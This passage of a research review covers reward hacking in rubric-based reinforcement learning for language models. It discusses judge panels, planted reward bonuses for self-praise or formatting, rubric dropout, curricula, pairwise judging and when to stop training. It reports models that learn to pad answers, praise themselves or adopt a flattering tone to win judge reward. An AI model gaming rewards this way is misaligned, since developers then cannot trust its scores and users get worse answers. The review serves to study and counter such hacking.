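No person compared the trained and untrained models' answers in this study, so its main results depend on the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and scientific experts on about 6,400 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, and the panel's unanimous verdicts did no better. There is therefore little reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when the panel rejected something that judge had credited. The panel rejected 15–28% of the new credits in the strong judge's runs, and these may include many that experts would have accepted. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because it scored only 75 to 76 and the HealthBench results also declined.

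Even the judges without the rubric had instructions. Their prompt required them to count false claims and to score a response that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, accurate one. Many people would agree with this rule, but it favours the untrained model's style, so the 78.4% partly reflects the prompt. On the other hand, model judges often favour long answers, and these three preferred the shorter ones. Blind comparisons by physicians would give much stronger evidence than another panel of models.

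Researchers can also avoid relying on an uncertain reference by planting a known fault in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself or a particular format. Reward hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of their eight training runs. Training without the planted fault raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Because the two runs differed only in the bonus, they are better evidence of cause than the Scale AI study.

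Hacking began sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, presumably because training increased it along with the other traits good answers shared. This pattern comes from six runs. If it holds generally, developers should worry most about features that often accompany quality, and length is an obvious candidate.

### Improving the judge and the rubric

The Scale AI study is good evidence for using a stronger judge. In ratings without the rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. It also costs more, and the expense adds up in training because it has to score every answer at every step.

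For some criteria, a developer can replace the judge's opinion with a program. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. Where possible, a language model extracted a value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compared that value with the correct answer. An answer that failed any essential criterion got no reward, however many extra points it earned. The trained model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than one trained only on checks of the final answer. But programs can't check most tacit qualities. The rule about essential criteria also doesn't prevent padding, because an answer that meets them all can still gain reward by adding a paragraph.

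A developer can also test a rubric before training on it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria and checked that the resulting scores ranked rewrites as the experts did. This check takes little effort and can catch a rubric that is wrong from the start, but it can't show how the rubric will perform on the unusual answers that a model learns to write later.

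### Changing the target during training

If a model exploits a rubric because the rubric stays the same, changing it may help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always had half the weight, and the older ones shared the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model compared each answer with the others in its group on each criterion, instead of scoring answers separately. An answer that beat 9 of 15 others on a criterion earned 0.60 for it.

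GPT-5.2 judged the resulting model's short fiction better than the starting model's in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. People also preferred the resulting model's writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, which makes this some of the best evidence for any of these remedies. But people didn't compare the new method with the fixed rubric. The method also changes both the schedule and the form of the reward, and the headline results don't show which change mattered more. An earlier study, in which a model drew up new criteria from pairs of answers during training, also supports revising rubrics as the model changes.

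*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that identifies how two answers differ, writes weighted criteria for those differences, and gives each criterion a verdict *vₖ* from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The score is the weighted average of the verdicts, Σ*ₖ* *wₖvₖ* / Σ*ₖ* *wₖ*, where *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so the judge picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. The team reports consistent gains over a reward model.

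Comparing answers raises the standard as the model improves, whereas a fixed rubric stops distinguishing between answers once they all earn nearly full marks. But Tripathi and colleagues found that comparison can make a judge more sensitive to an assertive or flattering tone, so a pairwise reward might teach a model those habits faster.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, with the same criteria left out for every answer in a group. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, checked progress on other questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for a model with 8 billion parameters.

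| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the best score. In science, training with the full rubric and stopping at the best score would have produced a model about 10 points better than using dropout and continuing to train. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences in medicine may be due to chance.

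Dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria as a block solved this problem and improved the results further. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to a late score of 27.0 in medicine, worse than doing nothing. The team suggests that the model was learning to exploit those same criteria. No version of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

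### Deciding when to stop

Stopping training at the right moment would have avoided much of the decline in these studies, but developers can't identify that moment from the training reward, because it keeps rising. To find it, they can have a stronger judge score a sample of answers every 20 or 25 steps, as both the Scale AI and dropout teams did. This takes far fewer calls to the stronger judge than using it for every reward.

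Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, they show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising relative to the likelihood with the rubric, the model has stopped internalizing the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

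The benefit was small, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the panel's score was at most 1.8 percentage points lower at the end of training than at the best stopping point. The signal also depends on the same rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Only a check that doesn't rely on the rubric can detect that the rubric is bad. The most direct check is to have experts who haven't seen the rubric compare the current model's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. The argument for doing this regularly is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. If experts preferred the untrained medical model as often as the judges did (78.4% of the time), about 22 comparisons would be enough to detect the problem, by the convention used earlier for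 sample sizes. That would take about 40 minutes at the speed of the lawyers in JudgmentBench. A sample this small could easily miss a model that had become only slightly worse.

The developer should also compare the current model with the best earlier version, since a model can be getting worse and still beat the one it started from. She should keep the experts' verdicts out of the reward. If she changes the rubric in response to those verdicts, she should use new requests for the next check. Otherwise she may fix the rubric only for the requests the experts saw.
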